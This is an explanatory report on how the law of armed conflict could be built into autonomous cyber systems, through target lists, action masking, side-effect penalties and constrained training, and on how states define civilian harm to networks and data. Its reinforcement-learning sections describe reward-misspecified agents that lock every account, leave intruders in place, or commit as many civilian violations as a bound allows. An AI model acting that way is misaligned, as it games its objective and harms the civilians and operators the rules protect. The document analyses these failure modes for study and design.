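# Encoding the Law of Armed Conflict in Autonomous Cyber Systems

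## What does the law require of an attack carried out by software?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Three of its rules bear on almost every decision to attack. Distinction allows attacks on military objectives and fighters, but not on civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require an attacker to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

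An autonomous cyber system is software that carries out tasks in computer networks without a person approving each action. States teach people the law of armed conflict through manuals, courses and orders, but no person is there to apply it when the software reaches a new machine in an enemy's network. Either someone has judged that machine beforehand, or the program has to contain some version of the rule, perhaps as a list of forbidden addresses, a penalty subtracted from a score, or a written instruction to a language model. Whether any of these can adequately replace the law depends first on what the law requires.

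### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 48 obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks directed at civilians, who lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a method whose effects the attacker cannot limit. A program that spreads can therefore start with a lawful target and still breach Article 51 if it goes on to strike military and civilian machines alike.

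Objects fall under Article 52, which treats everything that is not a military objective as civilian. An object is a military objective only if it passes two tests. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026) applies both tests to civilian infrastructure. Many parts of a network are dual-use objects, meaning that they serve military and civilian users at once, as a router or a power grid may. A dual-use object that passes both tests is a military objective, and the harm to its civilian users then counts under proportionality. An object's status can also change over time, for example if a router that carried an army's orders later carries only household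 traffic.

When a person's status is in doubt, Article 50 of the treaty requires an attacker to treat them as a civilian. The presumption for objects is narrower. Article 52 applies it only to things normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. If there is doubt about how such an object is being used, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using it for military action. The rule is hard to apply to an unlabeled server, since nobody can tell from outside what it is normally dedicated to. The treaty also gives no figure for how much doubt is enough, so a programmer can encode the default it requires but has to choose the level of confidence that overrides it.

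The proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 requires an attacker to weigh the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, singly or in combination, against the expected military advantage. That advantage must be "concrete and direct", so a vague hope of weakening the enemy counts for little. The rule tests what the attacker could expect when deciding, so an attack that goes unforeseeably wrong does not become unlawful for that reason alone.

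Article 57 sets out the precautions that protect civilians. It requires constant care to spare them in all military operations, not only in attacks. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection like that given to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations under the treaty. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods, to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The attacker must give effective warning to civilians who may be affected, unless circumstances do not permit it. If several military objectives would yield a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at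 the time, including military ones.

Most of these rules apply only to an "attack", which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Defensive software that strikes back at an intruder is therefore not exempt. States and lawyers disagree about whether disabling a computer or deleting its data counts as violence if it causes no physical damage.

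### Which states the rules bind

Additional Protocol I has 175 parties, including China, France and Germany. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel is not a party either, so the treaty itself does not bind these states. They are still bound by customary law, which applies without a state's signature and consists of rules that arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it.

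The standard reference on the customary law of armed conflict is a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of this body of law. In its chapter *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) conclude that state practice has made proportionality a customary rule, both in wars between states and in conflicts within one. The study's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* begins with distinction as Rule 1 and shows which kinds of conflict each rule covers, adding "arguably" for some rules in internal conflicts, where there was less state practice. Precautions are Rule 15, according to Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the law. For cyber operations, *Principle of precautions*, a page from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, pairs the treaty's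 articles on precautions with Rules 15 to 20 and a few others. Human Rights Watch reasoned in 2002 that the ban on indiscriminate warfare binds Israel as custom, although Israel is not a party to the Protocol.

The core of all three rules applies to everyone, but some of their details do not, and the presumption of civilian status is the clearest example. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* of 2015 stated that customary law contains no such presumption, for persons or for objects. According to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post on the law-of-war blog of the US military academy at West Point, the department had long considered a presumption neither legally required nor operationally advisable, but reversed its position in 2023. The department's announcement, which appeared as Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*,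 lists a revised passage on assessing information before an attack and a new one on feasible precautions to verify a target. The change matters for software because every program that sorts machines into permitted and forbidden targets needs a value for "unknown". Before 2023, an American designer could have pointed to the manual and argued that the law did not dictate one.

### A prohibition, a comparison and a choice

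The rules differ in logical form, and the difference is easy to miss when all three appear in one sentence about protecting civilians.

Distinction prohibits any attack on civilians or civilian objects, whatever advantage the attack would bring. Suppose that disabling a civilian water company's billing server would shorten the war by a month and hurt nobody. The attack would still be unlawful if the server were not a military objective. Whether it is one depends heavily on the facts.

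Proportionality applies only to targets that distinction already permits. It prohibits an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. This is a looser test than whether the harm is greater than the advantage, and would be even if the two had a common unit. An attack expected to cause considerable harm may be lawful if the anticipated advantage is great, and one expected to cause slight harm may be unlawful if the advantage is trivial.

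The duty to choose the least harmful means has another form again, because nobody can apply it to an attack taken by itself. An attacker has to know what else was possible. An attack that passes the proportionality test easily is still unlawful if a feasible alternative would have gained the same advantage with less harm. (Article 57 also contains duties of a different sort, to find things out before attacking and to stop when the facts change. A program would have to carry these out over time.)

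Invented numbers make the contrast plain. The law itself supplies no such units.

| Option | Target | Advantage M | Expected incidental harm H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Civilian object | 20 | 1 | Unlawful under distinction, whatever M is |
| B | Military objective | 2 | 9 | Unlawful under proportionality, if 9 is excessive for 2 |
| C | Military objective | 10 | 3 | Unlawful under precautions while D is feasible |
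| D | Military objective | 10 | 1 | Lawful |

A system that simply maximised M minus H would rank A first, with a score of 19. It would rank C and D in the right order and reject B. A single formula can thus reproduce part of the law and fail badly on the rest.

### How a system learns from reward

Much of the research on software that acts by itself in networks uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest score. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, drew on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments to describe how it works for the defence of networks. The program that learns is the agent. At each step the network is in some state, the agent selects an action, and it receives a reward, which is a number. The policy is the agent's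 rule for choosing actions, or more exactly the probability it gives to each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so as to make the expected total of rewards as large as possible:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A small network that many researchers use illustrates these terms. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning in computer security, describes its 13 computers, or hosts. Five belong to ordinary users, four are in a middle enterprise section (one of them is the defender's own), and four run operations, including a critical server that the defender must protect from intruders. The full state of even this network is enormous, so the agent gets a summary. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026)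 gives the summary's size as 52 bits, four for each host, covering the host's condition and any sign of an adversary. The agent has six kinds of action, such as monitoring a host, restoring it or doing nothing, which make 145 actions in total when every variant and target is counted.

Someone then has to set the rewards. Hicks and colleagues give a typical set: −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host, and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. Suppose the −2 recurs at every step while the intruder stays, and future rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). An agent that ignores one compromised host for five steps scores −10 + 0.5, or −9.5. An agent that restores it at once and then does nothing for four steps scores −1 + 0.4, or −0.6, so training pushes the policy towards restoring. If the penalty for restoring rises from 1 to 12 and the network stays the same, restoring scores −11.6,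 and the agent does better over those five steps by leaving the intruder in place.

The reward accounts for the people who use the network only through that −1, the penalty for making a machine temporarily unavailable to them. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent trained without simulated ordinary users may learn to defend the network well while badly disrupting normal traffic. McFadden and colleagues give the extreme case of a defender that locks every account because its rewards did not match the real task. Such a policy can score very well, so the fault is hard to spot. Of the 66 studies they reviewed, 23 modelled the security problem wrongly to some degree, and 10 did not fully specify the reward. A reward can fail to capture even the comparatively simple goal of protecting the defender's own network, and civilian harm in someone else's network would be much harder to put into a reward.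 None of the 52 bits that the agent observes in the example records whether a host serves a barracks or a clinic, so its policy cannot respond to that difference.

An agent built to attack would have the same parts, but different actions and a different reward. Researchers also train attacking agents. Of the 66 studies that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, six dealt with penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, and seven dealt with autonomous defence.

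### Where a rule can go in a program

A fixed program needs none of this training. Programmers write its instructions in the form "if this happens, do that, otherwise do the other", and a lawyer can read them line by line with an engineer's help. If the program must never act on a certain server, a line of code ensures that it doesn't. But the programmers have to foresee every situation that matters, and an enemy's network in wartime will contain some they did not foresee.

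A reward-trained agent usually has no such line to read. Fifty-two bits allow about 4.5 quadrillion observations, too many for a table with one entry each, so a neural network computes the policy from at most millions of learned numbers. The designers control what the agent can observe, which actions it has and what earns reward, but they do not write the policy, and they find out what it contains mainly by testing it.

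A language-model agent has general knowledge from a vast body of text, and its operators instruct it in ordinary words, such as "defend these hosts" or "leave that server alone." In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) compare such agents with reward-trained ones in a simulated network. They note that training agents on rewards takes substantial resources and that the resulting reasoning is not always explainable or transferable to other settings, whereas language models can give reasons for their actions. Hicks and colleagues see an advantage in agents that learn purely from interaction, because these do not depend on prior human knowledge, and attackers often exploit the assumptions people made when setting up a system. Language models are attractive for applying the law of armed conflict because operators could give them the text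 of Article 57 and tell them to comply, but the instruction is only more text for the model to process and does not by itself make any action impossible.

The logical form of each rule suggests how to encode it. Distinction calls for a hard limit, a rule that removes an action from the system's choices whatever reward it would bring. In the 13-host network, designers could remove every action aimed at one protected host before the agent chooses. A penalty would still permit an attack on that host if the reward were large enough. If hitting a civilian machine loses the agent 100 points but gains it 150, the agent comes out 50 ahead and will learn to do it.

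A side-effect penalty matches the duty to choose the least harmful means more closely. It subtracts an amount from the system's reward for changes to the world that the task did not call for, and a penalty weight, λ, sets how much reward the system gives up to avoid one unit of side effect. If H stood for those changes, option C in the table would score 10 − 3λ and option D 10 − λ, so any λ above zero would favour D, as the law does. Choosing λ becomes a problem when the advantages are not quite equal. If C's advantage were 11, the system would prefer C for every λ below 0.5. Article 57 refers to a "similar" advantage when it compares targets, but it does not give a value for λ.

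The proportionality rule requires estimating the expected civilian harm (H) and the anticipated military advantage (M), then judging whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. No statute or treaty contains a formula for that judgment. Designers might train a system on past decisions by commanders and lawyers, hoping it will judge new cases as they would. A hard limit would be too blunt, since it would have to forbid either every attack that causes some civilian harm or none of them.

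All three devices depend on the software having the relevant facts. They can be combined, and hard limits can be placed outside the learning system. Separate software that blocks certain connections will constrain a fixed program, a trained policy and a language model alike.

### Autonomous cyber systems on the public record

A cyber system counts as autonomous if it acts without human approval, so the definition covers simple programs as well as sophisticated ones. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, followed instructions that its makers had written in advance, and it ran outside any armed conflict. Ordinary network defences also come close to meeting the definition. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute observed in 2017 that automated responses to network threats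 already ran too fast for people to watch or control in real time, and asked at what point an automated response becomes an autonomous one. Writers still disagree about where that point lies.

Vignard also describes the early history. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held a contest in which machines found and repaired flaws in their own software within seconds while looking for weaknesses in their opponents'. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, alleged that a US programme called MonsterMind might eventually strike back automatically at the source of an intrusion. Policymakers, meanwhile, avoided the subject. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons expressly excluded cyber systems because, people familiar with the drafting told Vignard, including them would have delayed a document needed quickly for robots. At the United Nations, one set of expert groups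 confirmed that international law applies in cyberspace but did not address human control or the legal review of weapons, while separate talks on autonomous weapons covered both but hardly touched on software.

*Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that operators do not use agents trained in the standard research simulator on real networks. Language-model agents have come into real use faster. By July 2026, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) described autonomous AI agents as increasingly prevalent in cyberspace in *When AI Agents Attack*, though that description covers far more than military use.

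The most specific evidence of a military programme dates from October 2026. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reported on documents about a US Army Cyber Command project code-named ECHOTRIBBLE. One document, sent to potential contractors, describes agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and capable of "identifying and neutralizing" threats or targets. Article 52 also refers to neutralisation, as one of the acts that must offer a definite military advantage. A system that identifies its own targets would be making the determination that Article 52 governs. The United States is bound by custom rather than by the Protocol.

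These documents concern development. No public report has shown an autonomous cyber system in use in an armed conflict. Armies seldom announce what they do in other countries' networks, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none has used such a system.

The command describes its use of agents more cautiously than the contractors' document does. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that all work by its agents was for now "safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Staff watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides which of these an agent may do unsupervised. Eubank also said that the teams of agents check in with a human team every day. According to the same article, an agent can do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that speed, agents could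 take many actions between daily check-ins, and "human in the loop" need not mean that a person approves each one.

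## What counts as civilian harm when the damage is to networks and data?

Any penalty or limit meant to protect civilians needs a definition of civilian harm. Additional Protocol I lists deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, a list that works reasonably well for bombs. But a cyber operation can stop a bank's payments for a week without physically harming any of its machines, and lawyers disagree about whether that counts as damage.

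The disputed kinds of harm are also the most common. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, observe that few cyber operations on record have caused physical harm, while economic harm and loss of function are far more common. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has seen the same in recent wars. Its *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) lists disruption to water, banking and transport, and power cuts affecting hundreds of thousands of people.

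### When a cyber operation is an attack

Most of the targeting rules apply only if an operation counts as an "attack", which requires violence. That violence may lie in the operation's effects, so an operation that sends only data can qualify. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a page that collects states' published positions, finds wide agreement that a cyber operation is an attack if whoever launches it can reasonably expect it to kill or injure people, or to damage or destroy objects. States disagree about what counts as "damage".

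The meaning of "damage" determines whether an operation is an attack, and therefore whether proportionality and most of the precautions apply. It also determines which side effects count once those rules apply. An operation that sets fire to a military server is an attack under any interpretation. If it also knocks out a civilian network, the outage enters the proportionality assessment only if loss of function counts as damage.

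Israel takes a narrow view, set out in a 2020 statement, that an operation is an attack only if it is expected to cause death, injury or physical damage above a trivial minimum. It argues that physical damage has always been part of the term's meaning, which is why lawyers have never treated economic sanctions, psychological warfare or some kinds of electronic warfare as attacks. Loss of function counts for Israel only if physical damage causes it or is expected to follow from it, as when an operation cuts the power at a military airfield and an aircraft crashes. Denmark and Peru also count only physical damage. The narrow view also has a military advantage. Schmitt (2022), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities*, gives the example of armed forces blocking an enemy civilian broadcaster's transmissions to weaken support for the war, which they could do without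 breaking the rule against attacking civilian objects.

Michael Schmitt directed the Tallinn Manuals, in which independent legal experts set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The manuals are not legally binding, but legal advisers use them widely. Nineteen experts wrote the second edition, Tallinn Manual 2.0, published in 2017, according to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual*. Schmitt reports that they agreed that a permanent loss of function is damage, but could not agree on anything beyond that.

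Under France's 2019 position, an operation is an attack if the target can no longer provide its service, even temporarily. If the effect is temporary or reversible, the operation counts as an attack only if the enemy has to act to restore the system, such as by replacing a part or reinstalling a network. France does not consider it an attack to make a propaganda site unreachable for a while, and compares this to jamming a radio broadcast.

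Costa Rica counts any disabling of a computer, system or network as an attack, whether "temporary or permanent, reversible or not". It gives ransomware, which encrypts data until the victim pays, as an example. It does not count merely breaking into a network and copying data. Germany also does not require physical damage, and it makes the same exception. In a 2019 paper for two UN groups, the ICRC said that an operation designed to disable a computer or network is an attack, whether the means are kinetic or cyber. It argued that a narrower reading is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rules. Ireland warns that if loss of function did not count, an operation meant to cripple a civilian electricity, banking or communications network might escape the essential rules that protect civilians.

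A few states consider what kind of system the operation hits. Italy counts disruption to critical infrastructure alongside physical damage, and Pakistan counts attempts to delete or manipulate data that such infrastructure needs. A program applying their test would have to identify what a network is for, whereas one applying the French test would have to predict how the network's owners will get it working again.

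Most states have said nothing on the matter. Biggio and Kastelic found 24 that mention the notion of attack in a national position. They class six as restrictive, meaning that physical harm is generally required, and 12 as expansive. The other six either do not elaborate or want further study. These classifications are open to argument. New Zealand's 2020 position refers to physical damage, "including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take "equivalent" to mean permanent and irreversible, and class New Zealand as restrictive, while CCDCOE and Schmitt class it as expansive.

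An operation that falls short of an attack is still subject to the duty of constant care, and the United States has said that such operations must be consistent with military necessity. It is less clear whether distinction applies, because Article 48 refers to "operations", a wider word than "attacks". Three ICRC lawyers, whom Schmitt quotes, argue that this article, read with others, forbids operations designed solely to disrupt civilians' internet services, even if the operations disable nothing. Schmitt thinks states are unlikely to accept that view soon. Biggio and Kastelic are not quite consistent, because they state that distinction governs operations short of attack but conclude that the rules derived from it would not limit the one they use as an example.

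### Whether civilian data is a protected object

If a file is an object, deleting it destroys an object. The operation is then an attack, and the targeting rules apply to it, even if every machine keeps working.

Biggio and Kastelic count only 11 states that have addressed whether data is an object. Israel and Denmark hold that it is not, because the word has traditionally meant something visible and tangible. That description comes from the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, and Biggio and Kastelic also cite the first Tallinn Manual for the narrow reading. Both states accept that an operation against data can still be an attack if it will foreseeably harm people or physical things.

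Seven states take the wider view, among them Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France and Germany. Costa Rica reasons that medical, bank, tax and social security data have become critical parts of a digital society. The remaining two states want further study. The ICRC concedes that the legal question is unresolved, but argues that leaving essential civilian data unprotected would open a serious gap. *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (Zhou, 2026), an article by an ICRC legal adviser, adds that societies now store digitally much of what they once kept on paper.

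Some data is protected however this question is answered. Zhou notes recognition in discussions so far that rules protecting particular objects and activities also cover the data those objects and activities rely on. The law gives medical services special protection, so a hospital's patient records have a firmer claim to protection than a population register does.

Biggio and Kastelic test the two readings on an operation against a power grid that supplies two data centres. One runs simulations for the army, and the other holds civilian applications and social security data. In the first version, the operation starts fires in both buildings. Everyone agrees that this is an attack, but on the narrow reading only damage to buildings, servers and networks counts as harm, while on the wide reading the loss of civilian data also counts. In the second version, the operation deletes data but causes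 no physical damage. On the narrow reading this is not an attack, so no proportionality assessment takes place.

The wide reading can also favour cyber operations over bombs. If data is an object, the army's simulation software can be a military objective separate from the building that houses it. An attacker who would gain a similar advantage from either target may then have to attack the software rather than the building, because doing so endangers civilians less. The attacker would also have to distinguish military data from civilian data.

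### Positions since 2025 and the third Tallinn Manual

In 2022 Schmitt predicted that states would come to reject the physical-damage test, because civilian reliance on networks was growing faster than the military need to disrupt them. The record so far tends to support his prediction. Among the states whose positions Biggio and Kastelic cite from 2023 or later, Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ireland, Pakistan and Slovenia took the wider view of attack, while only Denmark and the Czech Republic took the narrower one.

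Colombia and Slovenia published positions in 2025, and both mention loss of function. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea issued positions in the middle of that year, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. Thailand's was its first, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' announcement, *Thailand’s National Position on the Application of International Law in the Cyberspace* (2025), lists sovereignty, the use of force and state responsibility among the topics the position covers. Biggio and Kastelic rely on New Zealand's 2020 text.

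The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, told a UN meeting in July 2026 that over 100 states had published positions, individually or collectively, on how the law applies to cyber operations. That figure includes the members of the African Union and the European Union, which each have a common position. Only 36 states had published their own by the end of 2025, so agreement that the law applies is much broader than agreement on what it forbids.

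A third Tallinn Manual is in preparation. The project began in January 2022 and was planned to take about five years. Its sponsor, the CCDCOE, invited experts around the world to suggest revisions in light of state practice. The 2017 edition is still the one in use, and Zhou cited it in April 2026.

A diplomatic process may produce guidance sooner. Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC published a first draft on 1 April 2026, after consultations with states, companies and civil society, and aim to finish it by the end of the year. ICRC's *Joint statement on the Global Initiative to galvanize political commitment* (2026) announced that the initiative behind the draft will hold a high-level conference in Jordan on 7 December. The hardest points may well remain unresolved. ICRC's *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), a statement to the UN in July, still urged states to concentrate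 on the limits that apply to non-physical damage.

### When a dual-use object becomes a target

The discussion so far has assumed that the harmed network or data is civilian. Much of what an autonomous cyber system would encounter in an enemy's country also serves the military, and the legal status of those networks and data then changes what counts as harm.

According to Schmitt, the prevailing view among states and many experts is that any military use of an object, however slight, makes all of it a military objective, or at least the parts that can't easily be separated from those in military use. For example, an apartment block can become a target if one flat is used as a command post.

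Schmitt's main example is the undersea cable. Undersea cables carry more than 95 percent of international data, and only a tiny share of it is military, but on the prevailing view they are still military objectives. A precedent dates from 1923, when an arbitration panel found that the United States had been entitled to cut a British-owned cable during the Spanish-American War because it carried military information between Spain and its colonies.

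Cutting a cable today could isolate a country, and the proportionality rule might not prohibit it. The rule counts damage to civilian objects, and a cable that has become a military objective is no longer a civilian object. Its civilian users lose their connection, but Schmitt argues that, on the usual understanding, this is not death, injury or damage. Treating loss of function as damage would cover a payment system that fails without the cable, but arguably not a laptop that merely cannot reach a foreign website.

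He suggests that states could adopt a policy of sparing dual-use objects if attacking them would significantly affect essential civilian services, or could require a minimum degree of military use before an object loses its protection. Zhou already holds that not every military use turns civilian infrastructure into a military objective. Article 52's requirement of a definite military advantage gives that view some support, since ending a trivial use may offer no such advantage. The ICRC also wants states to separate military from civilian systems where feasible, which would leave fewer dual-use objects to classify.

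States also disagree about objects that only help to pay for a war, such as oil exports. The United States is one of the few that count these "war-sustaining" objects as military objectives, while most states exclude them. Under the American rule, a bank handling the export revenue could therefore be a target, and damaging it would be the purpose of the attack. Under the majority's rule, the same bank could be a protected civilian object, which would make any attack on it unlawful.

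### Foreseeable indirect effects

Suppose an operation cuts electricity to a district and patients in a hospital's intensive-care unit die. The deaths are an indirect effect, but they count as civilian harm if they were foreseeable. CCDCOE reports that Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States have said that expected effects include indirect ones, and the ICRC agrees. Schmitt gives two more examples: an operation against a power grid during a winter storm, and one that causes starvation by targeting a food supply chain. Even states that count only physical harm must therefore consider how an operation will affect the people who depend on the network.

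It is uncertain how far attackers must trace the consequences of an operation. Israel requires a consequence to have "some likelihood of occurrence" and to be causally close enough to the act. The ICRC says attackers should consider all reasonably foreseeable direct and indirect effects when they assess proportionality and precautions. CCDCOE finds little discussion of how far foreseeability extends in the definition of an attack, and warns against assuming that every rule uses the same standard.

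A program needs a probability cut-off below which it ignores a consequence. In a hypothetical case, a power cut creates a 2% chance that a hospital's generator fails, which would kill ten patients. The average loss is 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 deaths, but a system that ignores every consequence less likely than 5% would record none. No treaty specifies which figure is right, or whether "expected" harm means a mathematical average.

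The estimate also requires a map of which systems depend on which others. Schmitt points out that such maps are hard to draw in cyberspace because the attacker may lack the technical means or the enemy may have disguised its systems. If the autonomous system's data omit a hospital's dependence on a particular substation, its estimate will leave out the deaths caused by disabling that substation, even if a local engineer could have foreseen them.

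### Three events and five harm counts

Three examples help compare the legal positions. In the first, a civilian network goes down for two hours and recovers without repair. In the second, an operation deletes a country's population register and no copy survives. In the third, an operation encrypts a civilian bank's records, and staff spend several days restoring them. In all three cases, nobody is hurt, directly or indirectly, and no equipment breaks. Each is a side effect of an attack on a lawful military target, so the only question is whether it counts as civilian harm.

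To turn the answers into a number, let the outage weigh 2, the register 10 and the bank's records 5. These weights are invented. The harm count is then

H = 2a + 10b + 5c

where a, b and c are each 1 if the event counts as harm and 0 if it does not.

| Legal position | Two-hour outage | Register deleted | Bank records encrypted | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage only, data not an object (Israel, Denmark) | No | No | No | 0 |
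| Permanent loss of function (common ground in Tallinn 2.0) | No | Probably | No | 10, if the register counts |
| Loss of function that needs repair (France) | No | Yes | Yes | 15 |
| Any loss of function (Costa Rica) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 17 |
| Physical damage only, but data is an object | No | Yes | Yes | 15 |

The "probably" is there because the register's servers still run, so someone could say that the equipment has kept its function and only its contents are gone. The last row is a combination that a designer could choose, although no state named here clearly holds it. It matches the French row on these events but would differ on others. For example, deleting an archive that no working service uses destroys data without stopping anything, and a machine that stays off until someone restarts it by hand may have lost no data.

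When H is zero, the penalty is zero whatever the weight λ. A system built on the physical-damage view would therefore assign no penalty to wiping the population register, and would wipe it for the slightest extra military advantage. A designer can correct this only by changing the definition of harm. Under Schmitt's proposed policy, a state that chooses to spare essential civilian functions could count their loss as harm even if it believes that the loss is not harm under the law.

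The legal tests also give only yes-or-no answers. On Costa Rica's view, a two-hour outage and a two-month outage are both damage, so designers must use the weights to distinguish them. Designers who count both loss of function and loss of data as harm must also decide whether to count a deleted register once or twice, since deleting it destroys an object and stops a service.

France and Denmark are both NATO allies and parties to the Protocol, yet the same software would need different settings to apply each country's stated view. The right setting for the United States, which has the best-documented programme, is hard to determine. In its 2016 statement, reproduced by CCDCOE, the United States tells states to consider the nature and scope of the effects and whether they are kinetic or non-kinetic, but does not say whether loss of function alone is enough.

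## How can distinction be turned into limits on what a system may touch?

Because distinction is an absolute prohibition, the most direct way to encode it is to restrict which machines the software can act on. Methods for doing this range from those that leave the software almost no choice to those that only make a forbidden act less likely.

### Limits from strict to loose

A list of approved targets is the strictest limit. The program may act only on machines that a commander and a legal adviser have checked and approved in advance, so machines that nobody knew existed are off limits. An approved list suits the rule on doubt much better than a list of forbidden targets, because a program with only a forbidden list may act on anything its designers did not think to forbid.

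Lists go out of date, however, because an object's status can change. Suppose a list names 50 machines in military use, and each week 2% of those still in military use switch to purely civilian use. After ten weeks, about 82% (0.98¹⁰) are still in military use. The other nine or so are now civilian objects that the program still treats as approved.

A trigger is a condition that must hold before the program causes any effect, such as the presence of particular military software. The program may reach many machines, but it acts only on those that meet the condition. Because this part of the check happens at the moment of action, a trigger can catch some changes that a list would miss. The condition must identify whatever makes the object a military objective, though, and this is often difficult because the same model of industrial controller may run a missile factory or a dairy.

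An expiry date stops the program after a fixed time, even if the software has lost contact with its operators. This limits how old the planners' information can get, though it doesn't help identify targets. In the example above, a two-week expiry date would keep the expected share of outdated entries to about 4%, and a third week would raise it to 6%.

Agents that choose their own actions can have all these limits too, and designers usually impose them by removing actions. At each step, before the agent chooses, a separate piece of software sets the policy's probability for each forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to one:

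π′(a) = m(a)π(a) / Σ m(b)π(b)

Here π(a) is the original probability of action a, m(a) is 0 if the action is forbidden and 1 if it is allowed, and the sum runs over all actions b. Say an agent has three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first would disable a clinic's server. After removal the probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. A larger reward for disabling the server could change π but not m, so the action stays out of reach. (Designers must always leave at least one action available, such as doing nothing, or the formula divides by zero.)

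The method is only as strict as the rule that sets m. The agent will find machines in an enemy's network that nobody has classified. If m is 0 for all of them, the method is no different from an approved list, and if m is 1, the agent may attack any of them.

Constrained training is looser again. Designers give the agent a cost as well as a reward, and the cost goes up by 1 each time the agent attacks a civilian machine. They then search for the policy that solves this problem:

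maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

E is the average over many missions, G is the total reward, C is the total cost of a mission, and d is the highest average cost the designers will accept. A common method subtracts w(C − d) from the reward during training. It raises the weight w while the average cost is above d and lowers w while the average cost is below d.

If d is 0.01 violations per mission, the bound permits 0.01 × 1,000, or ten, attacks on civilian machines over 1,000 missions, even if training has worked as intended. If each mission carries an independent 1% chance of a violation, the chance of completing all 1,000 without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

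Training also tends to produce agents that commit as many violations as the bound allows. Suppose a cautious policy earns 10 points per mission and never attacks a civilian machine, while a bold one earns 50 points but averages 0.05 violations. An agent that follows the bold policy in one mission out of five and the cautious policy in the rest averages 18 points and exactly 0.01 violations. Training will favour this agent because it satisfies the bound and scores higher than the cautious policy.

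Armies also hit civilian objects by mistake, and a reasonable mistake does not breach distinction. But the bound treats mistakes and deliberate attacks alike. It would permit ten attacks on machines that the system's own data marked as civilian, which an absolute prohibition would forbid.

Setting d to zero does not guarantee that a system will never commit a violation. Because the cost is never negative, an average of zero would mean that violations never happen, but designers can only estimate that average from trials. A system that commits a violation in 0.3% of missions would still complete 1,000 trial missions without one about 5% of the time, so a clean record of that length cannot rule out three violations in the next thousand. The trials also take place in a simulation rather than in the enemy's network. Constrained training is better suited to duties that are a matter of degree,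 such as keeping interruptions to civilian services low on average.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-documented example of such limits in a real operation, because security researchers took the program apart.

Stuxnet interfered with equipment only if all of a narrow set of conditions were met. It searched for computers with the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers, and then for controllers set up like those at Natanz, the Iranian enrichment plant. According to teaching notes from LMU (2026), the equipment also had to include motor drives from two particular manufacturers, running at 807 to 1,210 hertz, the operating range of centrifuges. Stuxnet's makers must have known the plant in detail to set these conditions.

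Stuxnet may well have done the damage its creators intended. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual rate of breakage would explain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) named Stuxnet as a possible cause in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* The link remains uncertain because nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

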